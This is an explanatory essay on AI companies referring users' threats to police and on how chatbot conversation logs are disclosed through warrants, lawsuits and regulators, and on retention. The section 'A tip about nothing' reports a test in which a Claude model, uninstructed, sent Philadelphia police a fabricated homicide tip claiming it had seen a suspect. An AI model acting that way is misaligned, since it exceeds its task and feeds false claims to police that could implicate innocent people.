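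On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It also banned his account. An Anthropic spokesperson called the report "our safeguards process working as intended". The San Francisco Standard obtained the police report, in which Anthropic says the man intended to kill its employees. He told the newspaper that he had been joking. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the police had neither arrested nor charged him by September 4, when the Standard published its story.

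His explanation doesn't prove the report was a mistake, since a man who meant the threat would have good reason to give it too. Brinsa mentions that, days after the messages, security guards stopped someone in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But if Anthropic believed the threat was urgent, more than three days is a long time to wait. The company was also reporting a threat against itself, which is a reason for someone outside the company to review how it made the decision.

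According to the reporter Daniel Boguslaw, Anthropic reported a man to the police for what he wrote, then refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. This was about as close as a police referral can come to revealing a risk without the content. Boguslaw objects that Anthropic withheld the evidence after reporting the man, and he sees the referral as part of a "pre-crime" approach in which the company also watches activists who oppose it.

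Police may need to see the messages more than a parent does. A mother who gets an alert without a transcript can talk to her daughter, but the police have to decide whether to knock on a door, seek a warrant or do nothing, and the exact words may be the crime. An officer who knows only that a man "intended to kill" people can't tell a plan from a bad joke. Withholding the messages may still protect the user if the police then have to persuade a judge that they need them. The company could preserve the conversation, give the police a short factual account of the threat, and release the words only in response to a warrant, though that might take too long in an emergency.

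In October, Anthropic's report about another user led to an arrest. A 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude early one Saturday that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. According to Brinsa's summary of the arrest report, software flagged her messages, a review team read them, and Anthropic contacted law enforcement. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

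Maya might also have had diaries in mind. People don't generally expect a team to review their diaries, but few would want a diary to stay private if it described an attack planned for Monday.

In a third case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and personal data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Anthropic withheld the messages in the San Francisco case. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the agency involved or the seriousness of the threat, but it isn't in Anthropic's published rules. Brinsa notes that the policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

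### A tip about nothing

The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police had a different cause, because no user had said anything.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, on the site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), says the company had barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and sending anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in and send ordinary forms. In its tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page did not describe a suspect.

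The tip did little damage. The Philadelphia police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks after the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

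The case shows why a system that reports users should not be able to contact the police on its own, though it provides little evidence about how well Anthropic judges real threats. If the tip had named a real person and the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have spent days investigating someone without any evidence against them. Police who receive many automated tips may also filter them more aggressively and miss a true one.

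### How the words come out later

Whatever a company leaves out of a warning, it usually still has the conversation. Several people can then get at it.

| Route | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company volunteers it | The company | Anthropic gives a user's messages to the FBI |
| Search warrant | A judge, on evidence from the police | Police seek the chats behind a threat |
| Lawsuit | The parties, with a judge settling disputes | Families sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge |
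| Regulator's order | The regulator, subject to a court | British Columbia's privacy commissioner |
| Leak | Anyone with a copy | Unnamed sources speak to Mother Jones |

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. It can also send a subpoena, a legal demand for records, to an outsider such as an AI company, usually without a judge's approval in advance. The company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand.

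The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American protection for email. It generally stops a company that carries or stores people's messages from disclosing the contents, even in response to a subpoena in a civil case. Police normally need a warrant to get them. The company may give police the contents in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but the act doesn't require it to.

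It is unclear whether any of this covers chatbots. An email company carries a message from one person to another, but a chatbot company is arguably the recipient of the message, and the act lets recipients disclose what people send them. If the act doesn't apply, users depend mostly on the company's privacy policy, on constitutional limits whose reach is also unsettled, and on what the judge in a particular case thinks is fair.

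OpenAI relied on the act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, which left open whether it could. She also rejected OpenAI's arguments based on Canadian privacy law and the ongoing police investigation. The police had not asked her to seal the logs, and the province opposed sealing them. No person or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, although the question had been pending for at least a month.

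Corley ordered the release of the logs on December 8. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for conversations that give practical advice on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about keeping those under seal. The plaintiffs had also asked her to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

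The public has a strong interest in those replies, and OpenAI's argument for the user's privacy would also have spared OpenAI some embarrassment. Still, Van Rootselaar is dead and can't object, and people she wrote about may not know they appear in the logs. If a conversation like Maya's became evidence in a lawsuit, it could expose both Maya and the friend who stopped speaking to her.

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner also wants the conversations. In February 2026 the office asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. When the company did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner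 is examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its replies could influence behaviour, which is hard to judge without seeing them.

People with no connection to any danger can also lose control of their conversations. The order to hand over 20 million chat logs in the *New York Times* copyright case is one example, but an earlier order in that case matters more for retention. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had erased. OpenAI normally removes erased chats within 30 days. The obligation to keep new chats lasted more than four months, until late September 2025.

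### What short retention would cost

An alert keeps Maya's words from her mother or a police officer only as long as someone protects the stored conversation. Encryption and strict access rules help against thieves and curious employees, but a company that can read a conversation can usually be forced to hand it over. The surest protection is to delete the conversation early, because once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve the evidence.

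Suppose OpenAI had erased everything in Van Rootselaar's first account 30 days after the ban. By the time of the shooting, those conversations would have been gone for about half a year. The police could not have searched them for signs of an accomplice or another target. The families would have known that OpenAI's staff discussed calling the police, but not what the staff had read. And if the conversations were less alarming than people now assume, OpenAI would have lost its best evidence of that.

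A company could, for example, delete the text of a flagged conversation after 30 days and keep only the date, the type of danger, the reviewer's decision and the reasons for it. This would help it recognise a banned user who returned, and would let a regulator check how quickly reviewers acted. But the company would have written the record itself, and without the text nobody could check whether a reviewer who wrote "fiction, no threat" had read the conversation properly.

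Most of the people flagged were never in danger, so an archive of only flagged conversations would consist largely of false alarms, stored under users' names. California's rule that companies keep records for at least three years after alerting a parent is narrower, because it applies only once the company has judged a threat credible. Neither approach preserves conversations in which the software missed a danger. If a teenager dies after a conversation that nobody flagged, and the company has deleted it on schedule, her parents and investigators may never learn that it contained warning signs.
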